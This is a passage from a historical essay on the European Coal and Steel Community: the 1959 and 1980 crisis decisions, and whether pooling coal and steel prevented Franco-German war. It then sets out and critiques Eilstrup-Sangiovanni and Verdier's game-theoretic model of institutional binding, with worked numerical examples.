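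The High Authority asked the Council to agree that there was a manifest crisis, so that the Authority could impose production quotas and restrict imports. The Council refused on 14 May 1959. France, West Germany and Italy voted against the request, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for it, according to Le Monde's correspondent in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (Laybourn, 1959). In a later account, CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997), all six governments opposed direct intervention, but the newspaper's record of the vote is more specific. Luxembourg did hesitate, and gave a firm answer only after repeated requests from Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister in the chair.

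Under the voting rules, the proposal needed the support of either France or West Germany. Laybourn noted that it would have passed if only one of them had voted no. Italy's vote could not have changed the result, because four votes were not enough without a large producer.

The governments had different reasons. Ludwig Erhard, the West German economics minister, preferred tariffs on coal from outside the Community and taxes on competing fuels, according to Time's *Western Europe Old Habits*. Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal. The French suggested that cutting their output to help Belgium would mean "exporting unemployment into France". Jeanneney told reporters that a supranational body had no business restricting the output of individual firms, an odd objection since Article 58 provided for that. He added that each country remained free to limit its own imports.

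Belgium had threatened to cut its coal market off from the others if the Council did nothing, so the ministers agreed to help Belgium alone. They raised the money for its partly unemployed miners from 2 to 5 million dollars, and the Belgian government got permission to subsidise coal prices. The High Authority also agreed to pay part of the labour costs of closing pits, but it could not make other countries share the cuts.

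The High Authority still had some power after the refusal. In the autumn of 1963 the governments could not agree on a common tariff against cheap foreign steel, and the High Authority issued recommendations that required them to charge at least 9 percent. CVCE reports that the French government deplored this use of supranational powers. The episode made several governments more doubtful about the High Authority. The High Authority ceased to exist as a separate body in July 1967, when the Commission of the European Communities took over its work.

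### Steel quotas in 1980

The Council finally declared a manifest crisis for steel in October 1980, though Alter and Steinberg date the vote to 1981. World demand had dropped after the oil price rise of 1973–74, and Alter and Steinberg report that steel prices within the Community fell by 40 percent in the first year. The Commission tried voluntary limits from 1977. Some French, German and northern Italian firms ignored them, and the Commission fined about twenty firms for undercutting its prices.

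After the declaration, the Commission could impose compulsory quotas on about 80 percent of steel products. Only West Germany had opposed this, and it gave way in return for a plan to phase out state aid. The Commission negotiated the quotas with Eurofer, an association of steelmakers. By then the Community was organising something very like the cartels that Monnet had wanted to abolish.

Cheating continued. Alter and Steinberg cite the economist Kent Jones, who thought that firms began to respect the official prices only when rising costs made those prices the most profitable to charge. They also point out that, at the same time, France was nationalising its steel industry and Italy was heavily subsidising its state-owned mills. Nationalisation was legal because the treaty left ownership to the member states, but the subsidies were harder to reconcile with the treaty. Even so, the Community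 closed many of its older plants during these years.

Alter and Steinberg think governments accepted in 1980 what they had refused in 1959 because they had tried national rescues, found them expensive and ineffective, and were glad to let officials in Brussels take the blame for closures. By then governments also agreed that the lost demand would not come back. This explanation is persuasive. Alter and Steinberg also suggest that governments felt safe because the treaty would soon expire, which is less persuasive because it still had more than twenty years to run.

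### Output, trade and the verdicts

Steel production grew fast in both France and West Germany during the Community's first decade. These are figures for crude steel, in millions of tonnes:

| | 1950 | 1955 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 8.7 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| West Germany | 12.1 | 21.3 | 34.1 |
| Saar | 1.9 | 3.2 | included in West Germany |

The pool did not keep the French and West German steel industries in balance. West Germany made 1.4 times as much steel as France in 1950 and almost twice as much in 1960. Only part of that change came from the Saar, a German-speaking industrial region that joined West Germany in January 1957, though its economic union with France lasted until July 1959.

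It is hard to say how much of the growth came from the Community, but some of it clearly did not. PACE puts crude steel output in the six countries at 31.8 million tons in 1950 and 41.8 million in 1952, a rise of nearly a third before the common market in steel opened.

The evidence on trade is limited. Ernst Haas, an American political scientist who studied the Community in its first years, saw rising cross-border trade in coal and steel as a sign that a common market existed. William Diebold, writing at about the same time, found little evidence that the Community had changed patterns of production or trade. Alter and Steinberg, who report both views, give no estimate of the effect in tons or percentages. They do cite a 1966 comparison in which French steelmakers needed 16.4 hours of labour to make a ton of steel, German steelmakers 12.7 and Italian steelmakers 10.0. One might expect thirteen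 years of real competition to have narrowed such gaps, although some of the difference could reflect newer plants and simpler products in Italy.

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Haas thought that firms and unions that gained from the High Authority's policies would shift their loyalties towards it, and that other industries would ask for the same treatment. He wrote that "political integration is taking place". A year later, the Council refused the High Authority crisis powers. The steel crisis of the 1980s was a better test of his theory, because industry and labour groups then bargained at European level with a Commission that had real power. But when steel went into recession again in the early 1990s, governments refused to repeat the arrangement, and they let the treaty expire on schedule.

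Alter and Steinberg conclude that the Community was mainly a "paper tiger". Governments used it when enough of them wanted a common response and ignored it otherwise. They quote the historian John Gillingham, who judged its first years similarly: "The economic impact of the community was slight." In his view, it had not reformed how businesses behaved or moved control of economic policy from the states to the High Authority.

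CVCE's *'ECSC' project* gives the more favorable official view, that the Community's success "went far beyond mere economic results" and that its real achievement was to reconcile France and Germany. Time, in an article about the Community's later troubles, also credited it with taking "much of the malice out of Franco-German industrial rivalry". Neither source shows how shared management produced these results, and the economic record offers little evidence that the High Authority managed the two industries closely.

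Sceptics such as Alter and Steinberg argue that the Community did little because the danger it had been built for, a Germany that could starve its neighbours of coal and steel, never appeared. American coking coal became cheap enough that France depended less on the Ruhr. But nobody could be sure of that in 1951, and a right to a share of German coal in a shortage could reassure France even if it never had to use it. Gillingham, who doubted the Community's economic effects, still credited the Schuman Plan with ending the contest for control of heavy industry that had wrecked every large attempt to reorganise Europe since 1918. If he is right, the agreement of 1950–51 ended that contest, and the High Authority's later use of its powers had little to do with it.

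## Did pooling coal and steel make war materially impossible?

Pooling coal and steel did not make war materially impossible, if Schuman's phrase is taken literally to mean that France and West Germany could no longer arm for war on their own. To prevent that, the treaty would have had to limit how much steel each country made, how much of it went into weapons, what the arms factories produced, or how much steel a government could store. In normal times it limited none of these.

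Schuman also made a more modest argument in private, that any rearmament would show up first in coal, iron and steel. This argument holds up better, but only for very large-scale rearmament.

### No ceiling on steel

The *Treaty constituting the European Coal and Steel Community*, an English text of the agreement, was meant to expand steel production, not limit it. Article 2 defines the Community's mission as economic expansion, more employment and a higher standard of living. Article 3 requires its institutions to promote the regular expansion and modernisation of production. Under Article 5 they were to work through "limited direct intervention" and act directly on production only when circumstances made it absolutely necessary. The preamble speaks of world peace and of peoples divided by bloody conflicts, but the operative rules concern markets. The closest the treaty came to capping output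 was the crisis quota, which was a remedy for a slump.

The French negotiators knew this. The Foreign Office's *Schuman Plan and Allied Controls in Germany* (1951) records a meeting on 21 May 1951 at which Monnet's deputy Étienne Hirsch answered questions from British and American officials. The French view was that all controls on German steel capacity should end after ratification, including the limits on electric arc furnaces, which make the kind of high-grade alloy steel needed for armour and gun barrels.

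The British also asked whether the High Authority's review of investment plans would hold back excessive expansion of German steel. The French said the review was not meant to restrain any country's capacity, although they expected it to check expansion for nationalistic ends. British officials thought it would slow the Germans down in practice, since French interests would be well represented in the High Authority. They were too hopeful, because a firm with enough money of its own could ignore an unfavourable opinion.

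The Allied limit on West German steel production was failing anyway. In the months before that meeting, West German mills were producing steel at a rate of 12 to 13.3 million tons a year, above the limit of 11.1 million, partly because steel for western defence did not count towards it. In February 1951, the British chiefs of staff had already decided that the security risk of lifting the limits on steelmaking capacity was acceptable, and they saw an advantage in doing so if it produced more steel for western rearmament. By 1955, three years after the Allies ended their controls, West Germany was making nearly twice the old limit.

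Derek Bok, later president of Harvard, published an early assessment of the Community that year. According to Aubin's (1956) *Review of The First Three Years of the Schuman Plan*, Bok saw great progress over the earlier situation, but he did not think the Community's survival was assured, and he thought it unwise to create similar bodies for other industries. Aubin found this perhaps too pessimistic. If Bok was right, France could hardly rely on the Community to contain German steel over the long run, since a German government that wanted to rearm might only have had to wait for the Community to fail.

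### No limit on weapons

An arms factory was just another customer of the steel industry, so the High Authority had no power over what it made. Article 3 required the Community's institutions to ensure that all consumers in comparable positions had equal access, which on its face gave a French gunmaker the same claim to Ruhr steel as a German one. No rule prevented a government from stockpiling steel in peacetime.

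The Allies controlled what Germans made from their steel, but they did so outside the pool. According to the Foreign Office record, the French expected the Military Security Board, the occupation body responsible for German disarmament, to keep policing how finished steel was used after the High Authority took over. Hirsch and his colleagues would have had less need of the Board if they had thought the pool itself would stop German rearmament. The Board's work ended with the occupation in 1955.

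The High Authority could ration steel in a shortage if the Council failed to agree, but here too the drafters wanted to protect arms production. Hirsch told the British and Americans that this odd procedure was meant to keep the Germans, who were not yet in NATO, from disregarding the needs of western defence. If the German minister blocked an allocation that favoured arms makers, the High Authority could impose one.

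The two industries also did not specialise so far that each country needed the other's steel to equip an army. Alter and Steinberg describe the steel industries of the 1950s as national and mainly serving their home markets.

Later events are hard to reconcile with the view that pooling removed the capability to wage war. While a member of the Community, France fought in Indochina until 1954, in Algeria from 1954 to 1962 and at Suez in 1956. From 1965 West German factories built the Leopard tank in large numbers. The High Authority had no say in any of this. Steel that could equip a French division for Algeria could also have equipped one to fight West Germany.

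### The steel in 10,000 tanks

A large tank force would have needed only a small share of West Germany's steel. If West Germany had built 10,000 tanks weighing 45 tonnes each, made entirely of steel and with no waste in the mills and factories, they would have used 450,000 tonnes. West Germany made 21.3 million tonnes of crude steel in 1955, so the tanks would have taken roughly 2 percent of a year's output, or about eight days' production. For comparison, Germany attacked in the west in May 1940 with about 2,500 tanks, most of them much lighter.

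The figure is a lower bound because mills and factories lose a good deal of steel as scrap, and an army also needs guns, shells, lorries, rails and ships, as well as factories to make them. A country actually at war is a fairer comparison. At the height of the Second World War, the German armed forces took very roughly two-fifths to a half of the country's steel, depending on whether one counts steel for new arms plants and for the railways.

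| | Million tonnes | Share of West German output in 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tanks, no waste | 0.45 | 2% |
| 10,000 tanks, half the steel lost as scrap | 0.9 | 4% |
| Armed forces' share at wartime rates | 8.5 to 10.7 | 40 to 50% |
| Increase in annual output, 1950 to 1955 | 9.2 | 43% |

West Germany could even have matched the wartime share. It could have given its armed forces all the steel output it had added since 1950 and still had as much left for other purposes as it made in that year. This would have done severe economic harm, because much of the recovery depended on that steel, but a government willing to accept the harm would have had enough steel.

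### Schuman's warning argument

Schuman made the more modest argument in his personal letter to Adenauer in May 1950. He wrote that any armament "would manifest itself first in increased production of coal, iron and steel", so pooling control of these industries would have a very calming effect in France (quoted in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier). For this reassurance to be justified, a rise in output had to be a reliable and early sign of rearmament, and someone had to be able to act on it.

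Steel output was not a reliable sign of rearmament. West German output rose by an average of about 1.8 million tonnes a year between 1950 and 1955, when the country had no army. Building 10,000 tanks would have taken as much steel as three months of that growth. A government could also have armed without raising output, by moving steel from housing and cars to weapons.

Judging by the 1930s, steel output would not have given early warning of rearmament either. German rearmament began in earnest in 1933, when the steel industry was still recovering from the Depression. Output did not return to its 1929 level until 1935, when Hitler publicly announced an air force and conscription. Until then, someone watching only the steel figures would have seen an economic recovery. Data on what kinds of steel the mills were rolling and who was buying it would have been more useful.

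In principle the High Authority could have found that out through its inspectors. Investment plans could give years of notice, because a large new mill took a long time to build. So the High Authority was well placed to notice German firms building far more capacity for heavy plate than the market needed, but less well placed to notice an arms drive that used existing mills, unless its inspectors were looking for one.

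Suppose that in 1956 an official in Luxembourg noticed that Ruhr mills were selling unusual amounts of armour plate. If the firms were charging their published prices, they would have broken no rule. The official could not have passed the order books to Paris, because Article 47 let the High Authority publish general statistics but not disclose firms' confidential business. If the French government had learned of the sales some other way, it could have complained in the Council, but it could not have cited any article of the treaty. It would have had to turn to its allies, who kept large forces in West Germany and had better ways of finding out about a secret army.

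An arms drive on the scale of the Second World War, by contrast, would have left Germany's customers short of steel, and the High Authority could then have shared out supplies and fined German firms that ignored its decision. But a German minister would have had to certify the fines before anyone could collect them, and a government preparing to attack France would not have done so. At most, France could have gained from Germany breaking the treaty early and in public.

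That would have been useful only if France and others had been willing to respond. They had enough warning in the 1930s. German troops marched into the Rhineland in March 1936, openly violating the peace treaty, and neither France nor Britain used force to remove them.

Schuman may have cared less about detection than about reassuring the French public, which a common authority might do even if it gave poor warning. The surveys that Norrin Ripsman cited do not show that it reassured people quickly, since most French respondents still had a negative opinion of West Germany in 1956. However, they could have disliked West Germany without fearing an attack.

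### The limits on German arms

French leaders did not act as though the pool had made war impossible. In September 1950, while the six governments were still negotiating the treaty, the United States called for ten German divisions in a joint western defence. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier quote Monnet's recollection that he and his colleagues thought they had removed all possibility of armed conflict in Europe, but now faced it again "from a different angle". Coste-Floret, who had recommended the coal and steel plan to the French parliament, later asked it to approve the European Defence Community as well. He evidently thought that controlling steel was not enough if Germany also had soldiers. He named two sources of modern German power, the Ruhr arsenal and the national army, and said that the Coal and Steel Community had dealt with the first and the common army would deal with the second.

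After the French parliament rejected the common army in August 1954, the western governments needed another way to limit German forces. Their solution was the Paris Agreements of October 1954, which took effect the following May. The agreements admitted West Germany to NATO and to the Western European Union (WEU), a defence pact that also included France, Britain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

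Adenauer promised that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and the agreements made the promise binding. West Germany also agreed not to make long-range missiles, guided missiles, strategic bombers or large warships. The WEU could relax this second list by a two-thirds vote if NATO's supreme commander in Europe asked.

The agreements also capped troop numbers, using figures the six countries had worked out for the rejected common army. West Germany could have twelve divisions, or about half a million men in all. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier note that West Germany could not exceed its limit without the unanimous approval of the WEU Council, which gave France a veto. Germany had used well over a hundred divisions against France and the Low Countries in 1940, so it could not have repeated that campaign with twelve, however much steel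 the Ruhr produced.

The WEU set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments to verify that West Germany was not making the weapons it had given up, and that no member held more major weapons on the European mainland than the agreed levels. Each member declared its stocks, and the Agency compared the declarations with defence budgets and information from NATO. Its inspectors then made spot checks at irregular intervals in depots, military units and factories, where they could see accounts and documents. NATO did the checking for forces under its own command. The Agency reported any violations to the WEU Council. It therefore counted tanks and guns directly, whereas the High Authority could at best have guessed their numbers from steel sales.

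The Agency also had serious weaknesses. A convention to protect the legal rights of private firms during inspections never came into force, so inspectors needed a firm's consent to enter its plant. France did not let the Agency check its nuclear weapons, and the controls did not cover Britain's home territory.

The German pledge also had a gap, because it covered only manufacture on German soil. In 1957 and 1958 the defence ministers of France, Italy and West Germany discussed producing nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle stopped the project when he returned to power in 1958.

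Even so, these rules applied to weapons and troops, and some of them lasted. The WEU lifted the remaining limits on West German production of conventional weapons in the mid-1980s. In the 1990 treaty that settled the terms of reunification, Germany renewed its renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and accepted a ceiling of 370,000 troops. The treaty did not limit German steel.

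### What nuclear weapons did to coal and steel

The Schuman Plan rested on a belief, widespread among officials at the time, that no country could wage war without a strong coal and steel industry of its own. This belief came from two long wars in which armies used up equipment very quickly and the side whose factories could replace it had a great advantage. Nuclear weapons weakened the belief because they packed great destructive power into very little material. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about six kilograms of plutonium and had the force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. Nuclear weapons also made it likely that a war between nuclear powers would end before either side could turn its steel mills over to making arms.

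The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, nine months before Schuman's announcement, so the plan's military premise was already becoming outdated when he presented it. But European armies still needed tanks and guns, and French officials in 1950 could not know how quickly nuclear arsenals would grow.

Coal also became less important to armies. Germany had made most of its aviation fuel from coal during the war, but by the late 1950s its forces could run on imported oil, which the High Authority did not control.

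The new strategic materials were uranium and the plutonium that reactors make from it. When West Germany gained the right to develop civilian nuclear energy, France proposed a European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier describe the plan as a monopoly over the procurement and ownership of fissionable materials, with inspections to prevent their diversion to military use. The coal and steel treaty had neither feature. France meant to continue its own weapons programme under national control.

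France tested its first atomic bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. West Germany made almost twice as much steel as France that year but had no nuclear weapons, so steel output no longer showed which country could do the other more harm.

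## Could the Community make Germany's promise of restraint believable?

The pool did not stop West Germany from arming, but it might still have prevented war by making a German promise of peace believable. In theory, a shared institution can do this if the rising state would lose at least as much by leaving as it would gain by breaking its promise. In the 1950s, West Germany probably had too little to lose by leaving the Community. France also probably could not have launched the kind of attack that, in the theory, makes such an institution necessary.

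### Why a promise was not enough

In 1950 West Germany was disarmed and occupied but likely to recover. It had only half of Germany's 1937 territory, but three-quarters of the population and most of the industry, according to *Uneven Power and the Pursuit of Peace* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2007).

Adenauer could promise that a stronger Germany would leave France alone, and he probably meant it, but he could not bind his successors. The Weimar Republic had also made promises before the Nazis replaced it. A weak state has good reason to promise restraint if the promise saves it from attack, but much less reason to keep the promise once it is strong. Its neighbours know this, so they may prefer to fight while they still have the advantage. This preventive war problem can arise even when both sides would be better off with a peaceful deal, because neither can be sure that the deal will last.

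Most theorists of war had concluded that states cannot solve this problem unless an outside power enforces their agreements. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier argued that states could solve it through institutional binding, which means using a shared institution to make a rising state's promise of restraint credible. The idea came from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's doctoral thesis, *Binding engagements* (2001), which applied it to the Dutch provinces after 1579, the nineteenth-century German customs union and postwar Europe.

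### The model

In the 2005 model, a rising state and a coalition of its neighbours divide a prize, such as territory, that is worth 1 in each period. The rising state claims a share, and the coalition either accepts what is left or fights. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The rising state makes one claim now and another after it has grown stronger, and the second settlement lasts for ever.

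The outcome depends on these quantities:

- p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, with p₂ the larger.
- c is the one-time cost of war to the coalition, in the same units as the prize, so c = 2 means that a war costs as much as losing the entire prize for two periods.
- δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts compared with this one.
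- x₁ and x₂ are the shares that the rising state claims now and later.

Suppose, for illustration, that p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.6, c = 2 and δ = 0.9. Nobody has estimated the real values for 1950. With δ = 0.9, getting 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10 in total.

The game can be solved backward, starting with the second period. If the coalition fights then, it wins with probability 0.4, so it expects 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. Getting 0.2 of the prize in every period is also worth 2, so the rising state can leave the coalition 0.2 and claim 0.8 without provoking a war. In general, the rising state can claim x₂ = p₂ + c(1 − δ).

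Now go back to the first period. If the coalition fights at once, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it waits, the best it can hope for is the whole prize now, worth 1, followed by 0.2 in each later period, worth 1.8 today. That makes 2.8, so the coalition attacks even though the rising state has offered it everything for now. In general, the coalition attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)² − x₁(1 − δ)

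If the rising state claims nothing today (x₁ = 0), the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.02. Any larger claim makes the right side smaller and an attack more attractive. Concessions today cannot prevent the war, because the coalition is worried about what happens after the balance shifts.

If the balance shifts only slightly, the coalition has no reason to attack. With p₂ = 0.32, for example, the left side is −0.012 and waiting can be worth 5.32. With the other numbers unchanged, the coalition attacks only if it expects p₂ to rise above roughly 0.36. It must also care enough about the future. At δ = 0.7 it would not attack even with p₂ = 0.6, because later losses would matter too little to justify a war.

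### What the institution must add

To prevent an attack, an institution has to satisfy both sides. The coalition will accept it only if it guarantees at least what the coalition would get by fighting now, which is 1 − p₁ − c(1 − δ) per period, or 0.5 in the example. The rising state, once strong, will stay only if it gets at least what it could demand after leaving, which is p₂ + c(1 − δ), or 0.8.

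Those two shares add up to 1.3, but there is only 1 to divide. The cost of war cancels out when the two formulas are added, so the shortfall always equals the shift in power, p₂ − p₁. The institution must therefore create at least 0.3 of new value in every period and give all of it to the rising state.

Each side also loses some sovereignty by joining. Under the model's assumptions, the institution must make up for both losses, so it needs α − 2s = p₂ − p₁, where α is the new value it creates and s is each side's loss. With s = 0.05, α would have to be 0.4.

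The new value also must not help the rising state win a war. If West Germany had grown rich in the common market and could have left with that wealth, the arrangement would have made the danger worse.

The model also explains why a rising state might agree to be bound. In the example, an institution that gives each side 0.5 is worth 5 to each, which is no better for the coalition than fighting. If the rising state would also lose 2 in a war, being attacked now would leave it with 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so it gains 4 from the agreement. It gets the whole benefit of avoiding the war because, in the model, it makes the offers.

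The paper argues that binding is less likely when the expected shift in power is large. But a large shift also makes preventive war tempting, so binding is hardest to arrange when neighbours have most to fear. When the shift is small, binding may not be needed at all. The paper acknowledges this difficulty only in part.

### Three ways to close the gap

An institution can create gains that a member loses by leaving. For example, a common market might raise everyone's output, and peace might attract investment. If the rising state gets an extra 0.3 per period only while it stays, it has 0.8 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier say such gains can only support other methods, because investors must already believe that war has become less likely.

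An exit penalty makes leaving worse, so the institution does not have to make anyone richer. In the example, the rising state gets 0.5 inside and could demand 0.8 outside, so losing 0.3 in every period after it left would cancel its advantage. That would be like forfeiting a deposit of 3 held by a third party, which is more than the coalition's whole cost of war. Countries can get a similar effect by making their armies depend on one another, with one making the steel and another the tanks, or by investing in things that would be worth little if relations broke down.

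The remaining possibility is to share out strategic resources so that the balance of power never shifts, which keeps p₂ equal to p₁ and leaves no gap to fill. The paper calls this "radical, and somewhat degenerate", because almost anything can count as a strategic resource in a modern economy, and governments would have to give up a great deal of control.

### Votes that did not grow with Germany

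The institution also needs a decision rule that preserves the original bargain. If votes followed economic strength, the rising state could remain a member, outvote its neighbours and change the terms. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier therefore expect members to require unanimity on the most important questions and to fix voting weights on the rest according to the balance of power when the institution began.

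They find this pattern in Europe. France, West Germany and Italy started with equal voting weight, and the founders did not raise West Germany's as its economy grew. Germany's voting weight was 9 percentage points below its share of members' combined GDP in 1952 and 16 points below in 1995. France's gap narrowed from 12 points to 7 over the same period. When they wrote, Germany had 22 percent of the European Union's population and 11 percent of the votes in the Council of Ministers.

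The coal and steel treaty only partly froze voting power. France, Germany and Italy each had 18 delegates in the Assembly, however much steel they made. But large producers had extra weight in the Council, and France would have lost it if German growth had pushed the French share of output below a fifth. Frozen votes are meant to prevent that kind of change.

The equal votes didn't reflect military power either. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concedes that West Germany was occupied and had no army in 1950, so there was arguably "no 'balance' to freeze". She answers that France could see that the Americans and British would soon lift the controls and wanted to bind Germany before they did. That explains why France hurried, but not why it offered an occupied country as many votes as it had itself. France's need for German consent explains the equal votes better.

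The equality eventually ended. Since 2014, the Council has counted population in most of its votes, so Germany now has more weight than France.

### How the European institutions compare

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier match the methods to particular institutions:

| Institution | Method of binding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community, 1952 | Sharing out strategic resources | German steel grew faster than French steel |
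| European Defence Community, signed 1952 | Exit penalty through a merged army | France rejected it in 1954 |
| Euratom, 1958 | Control of nuclear materials | France kept its weapons programme outside it |
| European Economic Community, 1958 | Gains that end on exit, and investment tied to partners | Trade grew quickly, but the transfers were small |

They read the Coal and Steel Community as an attempt to keep German industry roughly in balance with everyone else's. They point to its influence over who received coal, its loans to firms, and the subsidies German producers paid to weaker ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni puts the planned payments to Belgium at 3 billion Belgian francs over five years, or about 60 million dollars at the time. They also quote René Mayer, the High Authority's president, who boasted in 1956 that steel output had risen in every member country at once between 1953 and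 1955. Earlier booms had left some countries out.

But the paper concedes that the pool equalised growth less than people had expected, and it quotes Derek Bok's remark that the pool's first three years "cannot help but be disquieting" to anyone who had hoped to contain German steel. West Germany's lead over France in steel widened during the 1950s, so in the model's terms the pool did not keep p₂ down to p₁, at least as far as steel was a guide to military power.

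Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also overstates the High Authority's power. She writes that it could veto new investment programmes, which in most cases it could not, and that it ordered the Ruhr to break up its cartels, although joint selling of coal continued.

The common army would have come closest to penalising Germany for leaving, because Germany would have had to rebuild a national army from units mixed with those of its neighbours. France and the Benelux countries evidently did not expect this to be enough, since they asked Britain to promise to intervene if Germany tried to withdraw, which Britain refused to do.

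After France rejected the army, binding Germany had to rely on economic gains. Trade among the six grew by half between 1958 and 1960, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that Franco-German trade tripled in the common market's first four years. But the 2005 article counts only gains that a country would lose by leaving, and most of these fail that test. If Germany had left, its neighbours would probably not have closed their markets to it, so it could have kept much of the benefit. Britain's departure in 2020 supports this judgment, because the remaining members introduced customs checks but agreed to trade with Britain largely without tariffs.

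The authors think only the common budget clearly produced gains that would end if Germany left. It paid farmers and poorer regions that might otherwise have demanded protection from imports, and Germany was its largest contributor. Without Germany, they argue, the payments would stop, governments would restrict trade to satisfy those who lost out, and everyone would be poorer. They admit that, judged by the size of this budget, the European Union is "no impressive binding mechanism". The budget has been around 1 percent of members' combined national income.

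They put more weight on investment that firms made to serve the other country's market, such as a German factory designed to sell to France, which would lose much of its value if relations broke down. But such investment binds a country only if the loss from breaking away is larger than the gain, and they do not estimate either. They also mention the common currency, which would be expensive to leave, but they think its connection to security is accidental. By the time it arrived, few people still feared a Franco-German war.

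The dates are a bigger problem for the theory. The authors say that the prospect of war in Europe had almost vanished by the early 1960s. By then the common market had existed for only a few years, which gave firms little time to make the investments that were supposed to bind Germany. Between 1952 and 1958, when a recovering Germany should have worried France most, the coal and steel pool was the only one of these institutions in operation. So either weak binding was enough to keep the peace, or something else was keeping it.

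The theory also does not explain well why no such institution formed between the wars. Before 1914, many Europeans expected a war to be short and not very destructive, and nationalism made any loss of sovereignty unpopular, so the theory predicts no institution. After 1918, everyone knew how destructive war was, and France again faced a defeated neighbour that would recover. French officials did suggest economic integration, but the British and Americans dismissed it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier leave open why France did not go ahead without their support. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni adds that the French foreign minister Aristide Briand proposed an economic union in 1929, just as the Nazis were rising.

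### Could France have attacked?

In the model, the rising state accepts limits because its neighbours will otherwise attack, but France could hardly have attacked West Germany in 1950. American, British and French troops already occupied the country, and it had no army to destroy. France would have had to send soldiers into territory that its two main allies controlled, while much of its professional army was fighting in Indochina.

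Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier deal with this by treating the old policy of limiting German industry as the equivalent of a preventive attack, since it had the same purpose and France did attempt it. By going to "war" in this sense, France would lose German coal and American aid. But France needed American consent to limit German industry, and Monnet recognised that by 1950 it could no longer get it. West Germany could have waited for the controls to end, and in the model a rising state in that position has no reason to give anything up for an institution.

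Adenauer's wish for equal treatment and full sovereignty explains the German decision better than fear of a French attack does. France could delay both, and he accepted limits to get them sooner. The commitment problem was still real, because West Germany might have regretted those limits once it was sovereign. But France was threatening to hold up German recovery, which was a weaker threat than an attack and did not last long.

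Raising the losses from war would not have solved the problem. With p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, the coalition would attack unless its losses from war were at least 6, or six periods' worth of the entire prize. Above that level it would stay at peace, but only because resisting would lose it more than giving in, and the rising state could later demand whatever it liked. Even if it had never considered war, France would then have had good reason to want Germany bound. Binding can protect against bullying as well as replace war, and fear of bullying seems the more realistic motive for France in 1950.

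The model's result also depends on who makes the offers. In the model, the rising state makes them because it is the dissatisfied one. If the coalition made them instead, peace could hold without any institution as long as the shift in power was no more than (1 − δ) times the two sides' combined costs of war. If war costs each side 2 in the example, that limit is 0.4 and the shift is only 0.3, so there would be no preventive war to avoid. For larger shifts, according to the paper, it does not matter who makes the offers. France made the proposal in 1950, but the fear was about what a strong Germany would demand later, and by then Germany might well have been the one making demands.

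### What France believed about Germany

The model assumes everyone knows that the rising state will take as much as it can once it is strong, but nobody knew this about West Germany. Suppose a peaceful Germany would let the coalition keep 0.7 of the prize forever, which is worth 7, while an aggressive one would leave it 0.7 now and 0.2 afterwards, which is worth 2.5. Fighting now is still worth 5. The coalition should then attack only if it thinks the chance that Germany is aggressive is above about 44 percent.

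If France was unsure of Germany's intentions, the pool could have helped even without binding anyone. Adenauer's agreement to share control of the Ruhr gave France evidence that he was not planning a war, since a government planning one would have found the arrangement much less attractive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier reject this as a full solution because a sincere government can lose power. Their objection is fair, but evidence of good intentions might still have lowered French fears enough to get through the dangerous years.

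Germany's intentions may also have changed permanently. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni herself suggests that West Germany, like its neighbours, learned from the war that fighting was not a practical way to gain security or wealth. If so, even a strong Germany would not have made the demands the model predicts, and its promise would have been believable for reasons that had little to do with exit costs.

French leaders may have worried less about Germany than the binding theory implies. In *France and the German Question, 1945–1955*, Creswell and Trachtenberg (2003) argue from French, American and British archives that France's leaders privately considered the Soviet Union the greater danger. Georges Bidault, the foreign minister, called the German threat a "convenient myth" as early as September 1945. In March 1949 France pressed its allies to abolish military government in Germany and replace it with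 a small commission. In September 1950 Schuman privately told the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, that he did not oppose arming the Germans but wanted any agreement kept secret until the French public was ready for it.

A country with a strong motive for preventive action would not normally speed up its rival's release from occupation. Some of this evidence comes from what French ministers told American diplomats, and the ministers had reason to sound tough on the Russians because they needed American help. But Creswell and Trachtenberg also quote French internal papers that accept German rearmament in principle. They claim only that French leaders thought tying Germany to the West was a better answer than keeping it weak, not that France had stopped worrying about Germany.

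One finding supports the binding theory. Monnet wanted to postpone German rearmament until the coal and steel treaty was signed. He told an associate in October 1950, "if we rearm, there is no longer a Schuman Plan". The French feared that asking the Germans for soldiers would let them set conditions and take a harder line in the negotiations. Monnet was following the theory's logic by trying to bind Germany while it was still weak.

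### The coalition and its protector

The model treats Germany's neighbours as one player, but they were divided. Britain preferred to contain Germany through an alliance with the United States, and it rejected the pool. The paper's answer is that disagreement weakens the coalition but does not remove the problem. If both of the rising state's chances of winning go up by 0.2, to 0.5 and 0.8, the coalition will settle for 0.3 per period instead of 0.5, but the gap between the two chances is still 0.3. On this reasoning, France's quarrels with its allies should have got it a worse deal but not made a deal less likely.

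This reply works only if the allies were merely unhelpful. In 1950 two of them occupied most of West Germany and controlled its future, so they could have prevented either a French attack or a German one. The model leaves out any such outsider, but it is simple to add one. A guarantor that would fight on the coalition's side lowers p₂, the rising state's later chance of victory. In the example, a guarantee that kept p₂ below about 0.36 would remove the reason for preventive war even if the institution created no value.

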